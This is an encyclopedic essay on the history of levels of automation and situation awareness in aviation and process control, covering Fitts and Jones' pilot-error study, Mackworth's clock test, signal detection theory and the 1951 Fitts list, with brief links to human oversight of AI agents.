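# Levels of Automation and Situation Awareness in Aviation and Process Control, and Their Use in Debates on AI Oversight

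## Pilots, plant operators and the first automatic controls

Level of automation and situation awareness are ideas from human factors (also called ergonomics or human engineering), the study of how people work with machines and the design of machines to suit people. Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. The level of automation is how much of a decision or action people leave to the machine, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

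The ideas of levels of automation and situation awareness both grew out of a practical problem. When a machine flies the aircraft or runs the refinery, the person who used to do the work mostly watches, but has to take over if the machine fails. Psychologists and engineers have studied how well people manage this since the 1940s, first in military aviation and later in airliners, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Lawmakers and computer scientists have since turned to this research to work out what a person assigned to oversee an AI system can do.

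### A feedback loop, and the person outside it

A pilot who wants to stay at 10,000 feet can set the autopilot to hold that height. An altimeter measures the actual height, and the autopilot subtracts that reading from 10,000 to get the error. If the aircraft is low, the autopilot moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, to raise the nose; if it is high, the autopilot lowers the nose. The altimeter reading changes with the height, and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) explained to his fellow psychologists that its defining feature is that the difference between the command and the result drives the system, rather than the command alone. A controller on a water tank works the same way, with a float in place of the altimeter and a valve in place of the elevator.

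Suppose the autopilot makes the aircraft climb each second by one-tenth of its altitude error. An aircraft 200 feet low climbs at 20 feet per second, slowing to 10 feet per second once it is 100 feet low. After t seconds the error is 200 × e^(−0.1t), which is 74 feet after ten seconds and about 10 feet after thirty. In a steady downdraught of 5 feet per second, the aircraft settles 50 feet too low, where the climb just cancels the sinking. Engineers correct this with a second term that adds up the error over time and keeps raising the nose until no error is left. Delay is a harder problem. If the altimeter reading arrives late, the autopilot keeps climbing after the aircraft has reached its height, then overcorrects the other way. Without the second term, a delay of more than about 16 seconds makes every swing larger than the last.

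A pilot flying by hand closes the same feedback loop with eyes and muscles. In the laboratory studies Fitts collected, people tracking a moving target made about two corrections a second. He thought people probably relied increasingly on the feel of the control as a skill became habitual.

The pilot loses that feel when the autopilot is on. If ice builds up slowly on the wings, a pilot flying by hand notices having to pull harder and harder to stay level. With the autopilot on, the second term supplies the extra pull, and the altimeter still reads 10,000. The more closely the autopilot holds the altitude, the less the altimeter shows of the problem. The pilot can still find evidence of it in the falling airspeed and the position of the elevator, but has to look for it. If the autopilot then reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilot takes over an aircraft already close to the edge of what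 it can do.

### Automatic equipment by about 1950

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early autopilot, a gyroscopic stabiliser, over Paris in 1914, and airliners and bombers carried autopilots by the Second World War. In the 1940s engineers began to connect the autopilot to radio navigation. The December issue of Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) described a Minneapolis-Honeywell computer then on test at a government station in Indianapolis. The pilot measured two distances and an angle on a chart before take-off, then set them on dials in the air. The computer used radio signals to work out the aircraft's position to within a tenth of a mile, and a pair of crossed needles showed how far the aircraft was off the track. The pilot could steer by the needles, or throw a switch and let the computer steer through the autopilot.

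The same coupling could follow a landing beam. Instrument landing systems sent out radio beams that marked the line down to the runway in cloud or darkness, and most pilots followed them by hand while lowering the wheels and flaps, adjusting the propellers and talking on the radio. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) quotes an interview with an Army pilot who reckoned that nine times out of ten the wheels and flaps came down properly and the aircraft ended up off the beam. The alternative was a ground-controlled approach, in which a radar operator talked the pilot down. In September 1947 a US Air Force C-54 transport flew from Newfoundland to England under automatic control from take-off to landing, though this was a demonstration rather than normal practice.

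By the 1930s, refineries, chemical works, power stations and other process plants could buy controllers that ran on compressed air from makers such as Foxboro and Taylor. These held a temperature, pressure, flow or level at a chosen value, using the same two terms as the autopilot above. In 1942 the engineers John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published rules for tuning them. Compressed air could also carry a measurement along a pipe, so companies could move the instruments from the vessels to panels in a central control room. Operators who had walked among gauges and hand valves now watched rows of paper charts, changed a controller's target when needed, and switched it to manual if it worked badly. An operator had many control loops to watch, compared with a pilot's few, and a change might take minutes or hours to show its effect.

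### Psychologists in the cockpit

Before the war, engineers were responsible for machines of this kind, while psychologists selected and trained the people who used them. During the war, psychologists began to study equipment design too. Fitts, who headed the US Army Air Forces' psychology branch at Wright Field in Ohio, traced the first large studies to the Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge University. The unit, under Frederic Bartlett, worked on aircraft and armoured vehicles early in the war. American psychologists came to the subject mostly through selecting and training aircrew. The Air Forces ordered a unit of their own on 29 May 1945, and it opened that July. In *50 Years of Human Engineering*, Green, Self and Ellifritt (1995) called the new unit the first organisational commitment to such research in the US military.

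*The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts a wartime repair that became the field's founding story. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist then at Wright Field, had to find out why pilots of three types of aircraft kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The two controls sat side by side and looked nearly alike. In the C-47 transport they were apart and worked differently, and C-47 crews did not make the mistake. Chapanis had a small rubber-tyred wheel fixed to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and the errors stopped. Roscoe wrote half a century later, largely from memory and correspondence, but his account compares different aircraft as well as errors before and after the change, which is more evidence than most accident reports of the time could offer.

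There was also an arithmetical case for studying the person first, because independent errors in a system combine by their squares. Fitts gave the example of a system in which the operator contributes an error of 50 units and the machine 10, for a total of √(50² + 10²), or about 51. Making the machine perfect would reduce the total to 50, a gain of 2 per cent, while halving the operator's error would reduce it to about 27.

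### The 460 errors

Late in 1945 Fitts and a colleague at Wright Field, Captain Richard Jones, began asking pilots to describe in detail an error in operating a cockpit control that they had made or seen someone else make. Their companion study of instrument reading (Fitts and Jones, 1947, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*) describes the method. Fifty pilots answered a list of questions in individual interviews recorded on wire, and another fifty answered in groups of five to ten. Air bases and former pilots at universities returned another 524 printed forms. The accounts were anonymous, and Fitts and Jones kept only factual ones from the pilot who had made the error or an eyewitness.

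For controls this produced 460 usable errors, which Fitts and Jones sorted into six kinds. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed the counts:

| Kind of error | What the pilot did | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Took one control for another, or failed to identify the right one | 229 | 50% |
| Adjustment | Moved a control too fast, too slowly, to the wrong position or in the wrong order | 83 | 18% |
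| Forgetting | Failed to check, unlock or use a control at the proper time | 83 | 18% |
| Reversal | Moved a control the wrong way | 27 | 6% |
| Unintentional activation | Operated a control without noticing | 24 | 5% |
| Unable to reach | Could not reach a control, or had to duck down into the cockpit for it | 14 | 3% |

The largest group, 89 accounts, concerned the levers for throttle, propeller and fuel mixture. From left to right, the order was throttle, propeller, mixture in the B-25 bomber; propeller, throttle, mixture in the C-47; and mixture, throttle, propeller in the C-82 transport. One pilot who was used to the B-25 needed more power while coming in to land a C-47, reached left for the throttle and pushed the propeller lever forward instead. More training would not obviously prevent such errors. Fitts and Jones believed that pilots with thousands of hours might be even more prone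 to them than beginners when they changed to a new aircraft, because they had more habits to unlearn.

In another account, from Burma, the engine of a P-47 fighter began to fail on its pilot's first combat mission. He switched fuel tanks late, the engine quit, and he died trying to land on a sand bar. When his unit pulled the aircraft out of the river, they found the fuel switch halfway between two tanks, a position that let too little fuel through. The official finding was 100 per cent pilot error, but the man who told the story was not so sure.

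Fitts and Jones attributed more than half of all the errors, directly or indirectly, to the lack of uniformity between cockpits, and called that estimate conservative. They started from the assumption that design causes many accidents, and their material could illustrate that assumption better than test it. It consisted of errors that pilots had survived or witnessed, remembered, and chosen to report. They had no count of how often pilots used each control correctly, so the shares of errors they reported are not error rates. At least one newspaper drew the older conclusion that pilots were to blame from the same figures, under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*. The categories have lasted fairly well. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), a conference paper, applied adapted versions of the questions to flying, driving and computing, and found that the scheme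 for control errors carried over better than the one for instruments.

Many of the remedies were simple, such as using the same layout in every cockpit and knobs that pilots could tell apart by touch. But Fitts and Jones also wanted to make fuel flow automatic, with a manual override for combat, so that pilots could no longer choose the wrong tank. They also wanted to make it impossible to start a take-off run before completing the essential checks. Automation was meant to prevent human error, but someone would still have to notice when the automatic fuel system failed, and would depend on instruments to do so. In the companion study's 270 accounts of instrument errors, the most common specific mistake was misreading the altimeter, which had three pointers on one dial, by exactly 1,000 feet. Usually the pilot believed the aircraft was higher than it was.

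### The vocabulary and when it appeared

Most of the terms for these problems came into use after the equipment did. The word *automation* spread from the Ford Motor Company in the late 1940s. In 1949 Fitts listed seven competing names for his field. *Ergonomics* took hold in Britain from that year, and American specialists settled on *human factors* when they founded a society in 1957. Fitts edited a report in 1951 on *function allocation*, which means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines, and the phrase was in use by the early 1960s. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the term *supervisory control*, which means that a person sets goals for a computer, watches it work and steps in when needed. Sheridan and William Verplank gave *level of automation* its best-known form, a ten-level scale, in 1978.

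Other terms describe ways the person watching can fail. The *vigilance decrement* means that people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. Norman Mackworth published the classic measurements in 1948, before the name was in use. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode of an automatic system but is wrong in the current one. Donald Norman used the term in 1981. *Automation complacency* means checking an automatic system too little because it has been reliable. Air safety researchers wrote about complacency in the 1970s, and experiments under the fuller name followed in the 1990s. *Automation bias*, a term from the mid-1990s, means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the trouble people have noticing a failure and taking over when they have only been watching. Researchers described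 it from the 1970s on, and the name was standard by 1995. *Situation awareness* began as a pilots' term and entered research in the 1980s. Mica Endsley gave it the three-part definition above in 1988.

*Human oversight* means the arrangements people use to monitor, correct, stop or overrule an AI system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires it for some systems. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks without instructions for each step. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for decades, but this sense became common only around 2023.

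### The cases by date

- 1948: Mackworth's clock test of how long people can keep watch
- 1951: the Fitts report on dividing work between people and machines
- 1972: the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, and afterwards NASA's studies of cockpit automation
- 1978: the ten-level scale of automation
- 1979: the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after two decades of research on plant operators
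- 1983: Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on the ironies of automation
- 1995: Endsley's model of situation awareness, and experiments on taking over from automation
- 2024: the human oversight rule in the EU AI Act
- Mid-2020s: studies of people who supervise AI agents

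## Mackworth's clock test of how long people can keep watch

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force crews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. On each aircraft, an operator watched a radar screen, often for hours, for the small blip of a submarine. The operators were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report. The RAF asked Norman Mackworth, of the Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge, to study the problem. In 1943 he and his colleague Kenneth Craik sent Coastal Command preliminary notes on the best length for a radar watch. Mackworth also built a laboratory version of the job, because nobody at sea could count the submarines an operator had missed.

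### The Clock Test

The test used a six-inch pointer on an unmarked white disc. The pointer jumped forward one step every second, completing a full circle in 100 steps. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to report this. An alert person could easily see a double jump, but it was over in a moment and left no trace on the disc.

Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports a repeating pattern of 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, then ten minutes with none. A two-hour watch therefore had 48 of these signals in 7,200 jumps, or one in 150.

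Mackworth tested young men from the air force and the navy. On average they missed 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. Mackworth published these experiments in a 1948 paper and in a longer report, *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (1950). They became the standard demonstration of the vigilance decrement.

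He also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Men who watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour did as well in their next spell as in their first. This was probably the most useful result for the RAF, because two operators who swapped every half hour could keep a screen covered without their performance declining.

In another version, the watcher had a telephone beside him, and detection rose sharply when a caller urged him after an hour to try harder. However, Shalev reports that the extra task of waiting for the call lowered performance overall. Some men had a second display of an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour and were told to expect more signals then, but their performance still fell in the usual way. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, counts the telephone call as an interruption rather than as encouragement. The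 experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the call both interrupted the watcher and encouraged him. In a later experiment by H. M. Jenkins (1958), a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in a similar task, which suggests that interruption can be enough.

Telling the men whether they had caught or missed each signal also kept performance up, as did the stimulant amphetamine, then sold as Benzedrine. Feedback is hard to give on a real watch because when a radar operator misses a submarine, normally nobody else has noticed it either.

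### The half-hour limit

Other writers made broader claims about people as monitors. The foreword to Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, mentions the view that people are very poor monitors of machines, but only as one that readers might question. Bainbridge (1983) was more definite in *Ironies of Automation*, citing Mackworth's 1950 report for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms have to do it.

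The men in Mackworth's test caught 84 per cent of the signals in the first half hour and still caught 72 per cent in the last. Most of the decline had appeared by the second half hour, and performance then stayed almost level. Mackworth averaged his results over half-hour periods, so they do not show whether the decline began after ten minutes or after thirty.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, made this complaint about the whole literature. He plotted the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals on common graphs and found an average loss of about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35 minutes. Some studies showed much larger losses, especially those in which the eye had to follow a moving target, and about as many showed smaller ones. Few experimenters had measured how well people did before the watch began,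 so Teichner used each study's best score from the first half hour as the starting level. That choice could exaggerate the later fall, since a best score is partly luck. He called the decline "more presumed than established", which seems fair about its size but too harsh about whether it exists.

People who monitor real systems might do worse than Mackworth's men, who had a signal every two and a half minutes on average. A plant operator may wait months for a serious fault, and people generally catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. Missing a quarter of signals might also be intolerable in a power station. But operators might do better with faults that persist, such as an overfilling tank, than Mackworth's men did with a double jump that vanished at once. The Cambridge psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in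 view. The clock test is a good argument for fitting alarms, but it does not show that people cannot monitor at all.

### Why detection falls

One explanation is that watching uses up attention. The watcher must compare each jump of the pointer with the jumps before it, and doing this every second may use up a limited capacity faster than it recovers. In support of this, *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments in which people detected fewer signals when the ordinary events came faster, even when the proportion of signals stayed the same. Irregular timing also worsened performance, perhaps because watchers could no longer rest between events.

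Another explanation is that the task is so dull that people's minds wander. The effect of the telephone call fits this well. *The vigilance decrement* quotes Broadbent, who concluded in 1958 that people who watch one source for a long time begin to take in information from other sources for brief intervals.

Watchers may also become less willing to report doubtful signals, even though they still see them. Experimenters usually give people a short practice run with frequent signals, so they begin the real test expecting many more signals than they get, and gradually adjust. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig found support for this in 30 published studies, in which people at first reported more signals than there were and then moved towards the true number. If he was right, part of the decline is a reasonable response to experience.

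Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, offers a way to tell these explanations apart. Suppose each event makes an impression on the watcher, with an average strength of 0 for ordinary events and 2 for signals, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The watcher reports a signal whenever the impression is stronger than a chosen level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

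With the criterion at 1, the watcher catches 84 per cent of signals and falsely reports 16 per cent of ordinary events. Detection could then fall to 69 per cent in several ways:

| What changes | Signals caught | False reports | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of watch) | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| The criterion rises to 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
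| The watcher pays no attention 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

An experimenter who counts only the signals caught cannot tell the last three rows apart. Counting false reports as well distinguishes a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity. Inattention is harder to identify because it lowers the numbers in both columns, which looks like a mixture of the other two.

The first experiments of this kind gave conflicting results. As *The vigilance decrement* recounts, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in 1963 that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held steady. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell when people watched for brief pauses in the smooth sweep of a clock hand. In 1968 Jane Mackworth compared the sweeping hand with Norman Mackworth's jumping pointer and found that sensitivity fell only with the sweeping hand.

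In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed a rule to account for such differences. He played people sounds at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual and so had to remember the usual loudness. The criterion became stricter in every group, but sensitivity fell only among those who compared loudness at the faster rate. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule would not predict it.

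Much of this evidence has a weakness that is clear in the clock test, where people make very few false reports. Suppose signals average 4 rather than 2, and the criterion is 3. The watcher still catches 84 per cent of signals but makes only two or three false reports among the 1,788 ordinary jumps in half an hour. If the criterion rises to 3.5, detection falls to 69 per cent and false reports to fewer than one. If sensitivity falls instead, false reports stay at two or three. The choice between the explanations depends on about two responses per person. Teichner left signal detection measures out of his analysis partly for this reason.

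David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that when false reports are already close to zero, a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity because false reports cannot fall much further. In their experiment, people watched a series of words and reported the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false reports. When Thomson's team compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found a shift in the criterion but not in sensitivity. In 2017, Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the theory and the method.

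Later work has given more weight to inattention. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied the strength of the signal, which helps reveal lapses because someone who is not attending will miss even an obvious signal. They found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. Another team applied the same method to a large earlier dataset and found that lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that low false-report rates and lapses can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but rejects the claim that it never falls. That seems right. A stricter criterion is the most consistent finding, and how much sensitivity people lose probably depends on the task.

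### Laboratory watches and real ones

The clock test left out much of real watch duty. The men had one simple display and little practice, and missing a signal had no consequences for them. *The vigilance decrement* finds much of the later research somewhat unrealistic too, as experimenters set out to test particular theories.

The objection has some experimental support. In the 1960s Jack Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear. Over several hours, performance declined little or not at all. But in another study, where people watched three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal. Practice also matters. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could pick out certain targets almost automatically. They then detected those targets at a steady rate throughout the watch.

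Defenders of the research can answer that the problem was first seen in the field. The radar operators over the Bay of Biscay were trained men in wartime, and they missed more as the watch went on. By 1977 about half of some 30 newer signal detection studies came from industry rather than the laboratory, and across the whole set the criterion for reporting a signal again became stricter with time. Making laboratory measurements more precise can also make the task less realistic. Experimenters need plenty of false reports to measure sensitivity reliably, so they use fainter signals or ask for a judgement after every event, which few real watches involve.

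In real monitoring jobs, a machine also often does most of the detecting, which introduces the problem of automation complacency. Mackworth's men had no such help and knew they had to catch every double jump themselves.

For someone designing a control room, the decline over time may matter less than the number of misses. Adams's subjects performed steadily for hours, but they missed many signals throughout.

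## The 1951 Fitts report on dividing work between people and machines

In the summer of 1950 ten American psychologists met to decide what people should do in a future system for guiding aircraft. They had read Mackworth, and his results shaped much of their advice. The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body that planned navigation equipment for civil and military flying, paid for the work. The National Research Council ran it through Ohio State University, where Fitts now had a laboratory. Fitts and colleagues wrote their first draft in ten days that August, revised it three times after comments from more than 25 outside experts, and delivered 84 pages on 14 March 1951. The ten included Chapanis, who had attached the rubber-tyred wheel to the wheel control in 1943. The group declined to credit any chapter to an individual, so any of the ten may have drafted the famous list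 in the third chapter, which is named after Fitts, the editor.

In heavy traffic, controllers kept arriving aircraft apart by holding them in a stack, one above another, and bringing them down a layer at a time. Delays occasionally reached several hours. Fitts had interviewed pilots and controllers on the Berlin Airlift in 1948 and found that crews who took off three or four minutes apart could not keep that spacing on the way. Aircraft would therefore arrive at irregular intervals even if they took off exactly on time, and someone or something near the airport had to space their landings evenly. Radar and computers might do part of this, and the board had to decide which part before its engineers built anything. The psychologists thought they could help most with that decision, which specialists now call function allocation.

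### Four possible jobs for the operator

Fitts and colleagues began their third chapter with four ways of running air traffic:

- Machines do everything, and people only build and maintain them.
- Machines control the traffic while a person watches for trouble and takes over in an emergency.
- Machines do most of the work, but a person routinely performs certain critical functions, such as planning and deciding.
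- People control the traffic, much as they did in 1950, with better displays, radio links and computers to help them.

They offered the four options as a range and did not claim that all were equally practical. They judged the obvious compromise, an automatic system with a person standing by, to be a poor one.

Their main reason was alertness. To make sensible decisions in an emergency, a person has to know what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. Suppose a computer has been spacing twelve aircraft and fails. A controller who had been handling the aircraft would know which one had just started down, which was short of fuel and which pilot was slow to answer, while one who had been watching the computer might see only twelve blips. The person standing by therefore has to follow the traffic closely all the time, but the psychologists called monitoring "one of the worst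 kinds of work situations" for keeping anyone alert. They concluded that designers should give operators active tasks, because activity keeps people attentive and maintains their skills, and that the tasks should be interesting in themselves. They admitted that nobody had a simple recipe for making a job interesting.

The psychologists had much less evidence about overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and people familiar with the industry believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. The psychologists treated this as a guess and suggested checking it against exchange records from wartime, floods and power failures.

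The Fitts report was firmer about error. It argued that safety should not rest mainly on human alertness, because machines, although they also fail, generally make fewer mistakes than people in a well-defined function. This led to the chapter's boldest proposal, that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. For example, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The controller would still do the active work of choosing routes and the order of landing, while the machine, which does not get bored, would do the checking. Railways already divided the work this way, with people keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment doing most of the guarding against collisions.

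Airliners later carried devices that work on this principle, such as the alarm that sounds when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, and some companies now use software to check the actions of AI agents. But a checking machine catches only what its designers built it to detect. A rule against two aircraft occupying the same block of space is easy to write, but a foolish instruction that breaks no rule will pass. A person also has to notice if the checking machine breaks.

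The psychologists' confidence in these claims varied across the report. In the third chapter they called the two rules for designers well supported, but in their research plans they treated the idea that people cannot monitor automatic equipment efficiently as a hypothesis to test in power plants and at military lookout posts. They also conceded that men did monitor electrical substations, and might sometimes do it more dependably than a machine. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee overseeing the project and wrote the foreword, expected disagreement on this point but believed that experiments could settle it. The direct evidence in 1951 was mostly Mackworth's, and it was weak support for the general claim that people are poor monitors. The narrower warning, that engineers should be very cautious in assuming someone can watch a complex machine and take over when it breaks, needed less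 evidence because it followed from what the person would have to know.

### The eleven statements

Fitts and colleagues compared people with machines in general only after this. They warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. At the end of the chapter, they listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which the machines surpassed people.

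| Better in 1951 | At what | Example or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | The eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night |
| People | Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | A driver knows his own car from any angle, in any light, clean or dusty |
| People | Improvising and changing procedures | People try many kinds of solution to one problem, a machine only those its designer planned |
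| People | Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part when needed | New facts join a mass of older material and come back years later |
| People | Reasoning from particular cases to a general rule | The original idea behind Einstein's theory |
| People | Exercising judgement | A controller meets an emergency slightly different from any before |
| Machines | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Pilots took 1.55 seconds to begin levelling an aircraft by instruments |
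| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine work | Fewer errors, more uniform results and no boredom |
| Machines | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing one task's figures from their minds before the next |
| Machines | Reasoning from given rules to their consequences, including arithmetic | A computer can go through every possible deduction and reject the invalid ones |
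| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can attend to only one hard problem at a time |

The figure for pilots came from experiments in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented them in the air, then uncovered either the instruments or the view outside. Pilots took 1.55 seconds to move a control when using the instruments and 1.35 seconds when using the view outside. At 150 miles an hour, an aircraft travels about 340 feet in 1.55 seconds.

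The list was rougher than its later fame suggests. The summary at the front of the report has six entries each for people and machines, because it separates speed from power. It also has "memory" where the chapter has judgement, although long-term storage is already there. The psychologists called the comparison a starting point and said designers needed far more specific information. Designers who apply the list literally assign each function in a system to whichever side is listed as better at that kind of task. They would have the computer work out twelve arrival times and the controller decide what to do about an aircraft that is low on fuel and has lost its radio.

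Several things that mattered to the group do not fit into such a procedure. Fitts and colleagues noted that for any fixed budget there is probably one best mix of people and equipment, and that the cheapest mix to buy may be expensive to staff. Most control centres had recently installed new flight-tracking boards, placed so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants no longer learned the job by watching, and the government might have to open schools to train controllers. A pilot who relied too much on the autopilot, or always used automatic landing equipment, might lose the skill of doing it by hand. Even if an automatic landing system outperformed the pilot on every landing, using it every time might be a mistake if the pilot has to land when it fails. Bainbridge took the worry about lost skill much further in 1983. Automatic equipment also needs technicians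 to adjust it, and their mistakes can do as much harm as a pilot's.

### Arguments against comparing people with machines

Engineers took up the list much more readily than the rest of the report. BioTechnology, Inc., an American contractor, reviewed earlier methods and named three longer lists from 1974 to 1980, along with simulations and step-by-step guides. Despite this added detail, in a 1983 report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission the firm called the allocation of control functions "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems become more complex. The Fitts list was still the most widely used technique of its kind in 1997, according to a survey cited in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

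In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan tried to explain why a decade of further work had produced nothing better than the list. He thought the facts on it were correct but that comparing people with machines was a mistake. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe what a person does in terms that also apply to machines, such as speed, accuracy or storage. But once a task can be described that exactly, somebody can usually build a machine to do it better, so every comparison eventually leads to replacing the person. Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, machines are the reverse, and a system needs both.

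Fitts had already reached a similar conclusion. In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, he wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could presumably build a device to perform it as well or better. If engineers could not build one, he argued, that only showed how little psychologists knew. He said he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

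Chapanis also became a critic of the list. De Winter and Dodou count his 1965 article among those arguing that advances in machines had made parts of the list outdated, and among those objecting that it left out matters such as costs, motivation and social values. The second objection is fair to the list but less fair to the rest of the report, which Chapanis had helped to write. He was still commenting on the question in 1997, when specialists formally debated whether anyone could ever allocate functions rationally, as Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues recount in *Can the allocation of function between humans and machines ever be done* (1998).

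Jordan's argument shows that machines may eventually outperform people at any ability in the human column, as the 1951 group had said themselves. It is a less convincing reason to stop comparing the two. An engineer designing a control centre in 1951 still had to decide whether a clerk or a computer would work out the arrival times, and the computer's faster arithmetic was a good reason to choose it.

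### Whether automation replaces one part of a job

A different objection is that allocating functions from the list assumes a machine can take over the parts of a job it does better without changing the rest. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected this assumption, which critics call the substitution myth. (The first half of the title is a nickname for the list, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because a new machine changes what the people around it have to do, giving them new strengths and new ways to fail. They said designers should ask how people and automation can work together instead of "who does what".

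Dekker and Woods had gathered evidence in air traffic control. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* examined proposals from the 1990s to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. The plan resembles an allocation taken straight from the Fitts list, with routine work for the equipment and unusual cases for the person. Because no such system existed, the researchers taught the proposed rules to working controllers, airline pilots and dispatchers, then gave them invented incidents to resolve together, such as a radio failure, an approaching line of thunderstorms or a loss of cabin pressure.

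The controllers had difficulty deciding when to intervene. If they stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify taking control back from the pilots, and they delayed traffic and added to their own workload. If they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. A computer alarm set to go off at a threshold did not help much because, whatever the threshold, it tended to come too early or too late. Under the old arrangement, controllers directed every aircraft from the start and did not face this decision. The new system removed routine work but added a difficult task that nobody had planned.

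The researchers used invented incidents that they chose to be awkward, so the study cannot show how often controllers would face this dilemma in practice. But Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report of something similar in newly automated steel plants. Supervisors could not see what the automatic controls were doing about a fault and did not know whether their own action would interfere, so they often let the fault grow.

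*The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes another case, a study of operating theatres that had installed new computerised monitors for heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the instruments to zero and rearrange the screen before each procedure. They came to call this the "normal" screen, even though they had to set it up each time. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that systems work because people keep adapting to fill gaps in the design, and that designers who try to remove this variability make the gaps harder to fill.

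Their history of the field is less reliable. They present Fitts as wanting to engineer the worker and quote him as complaining that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century French mechanics textbook. Viteles quoted it in his foreword to illustrate an older outlook, in which employers selected and trained people to suit the machines, and then said that psychologists were turning away from that outlook.

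The substitution objection is strong against the list but weaker against the 1951 report as a whole. Fitts and colleagues did not expect controllers to keep the same grasp of the traffic once a machine had taken over the routine work, and they expected pilots to lose skills they no longer used. So they saw that handing one part of a job to a machine can damage the rest. But they left this out of the list, which gives each ability separately and does not describe how one depends on another.

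### The defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have already automated, but not as a guide for design. They argue that the theory is plausible, simple and easy to understand, and that it fits the facts in many fields. Designers automate a function when a machine does it better and otherwise leave it to people. In aircraft, robots and cars, machines mostly collect data and carry out routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. De Winter and Dodou also argue that more elaborate models often need long calculations for simple tasks, and that researchers have tried many of them only in the laboratory. They add that describing people and machines as a team does not help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function.

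The last point is a good one, and Dekker and Woods's advice does leave that engineer without much to go on. The larger claim is weaker, because it is close to a truism that companies do not usually buy machines to do a job worse. Where the theory makes a definite prediction, it can be wrong. The 1951 group thought machines were better monitors than people, yet designers kept giving pilots and plant operators systems to monitor, because somebody had to be there when the automation failed. The defence also changes the purpose of the list, which Fitts and colleagues wrote to help planners choose what to build.

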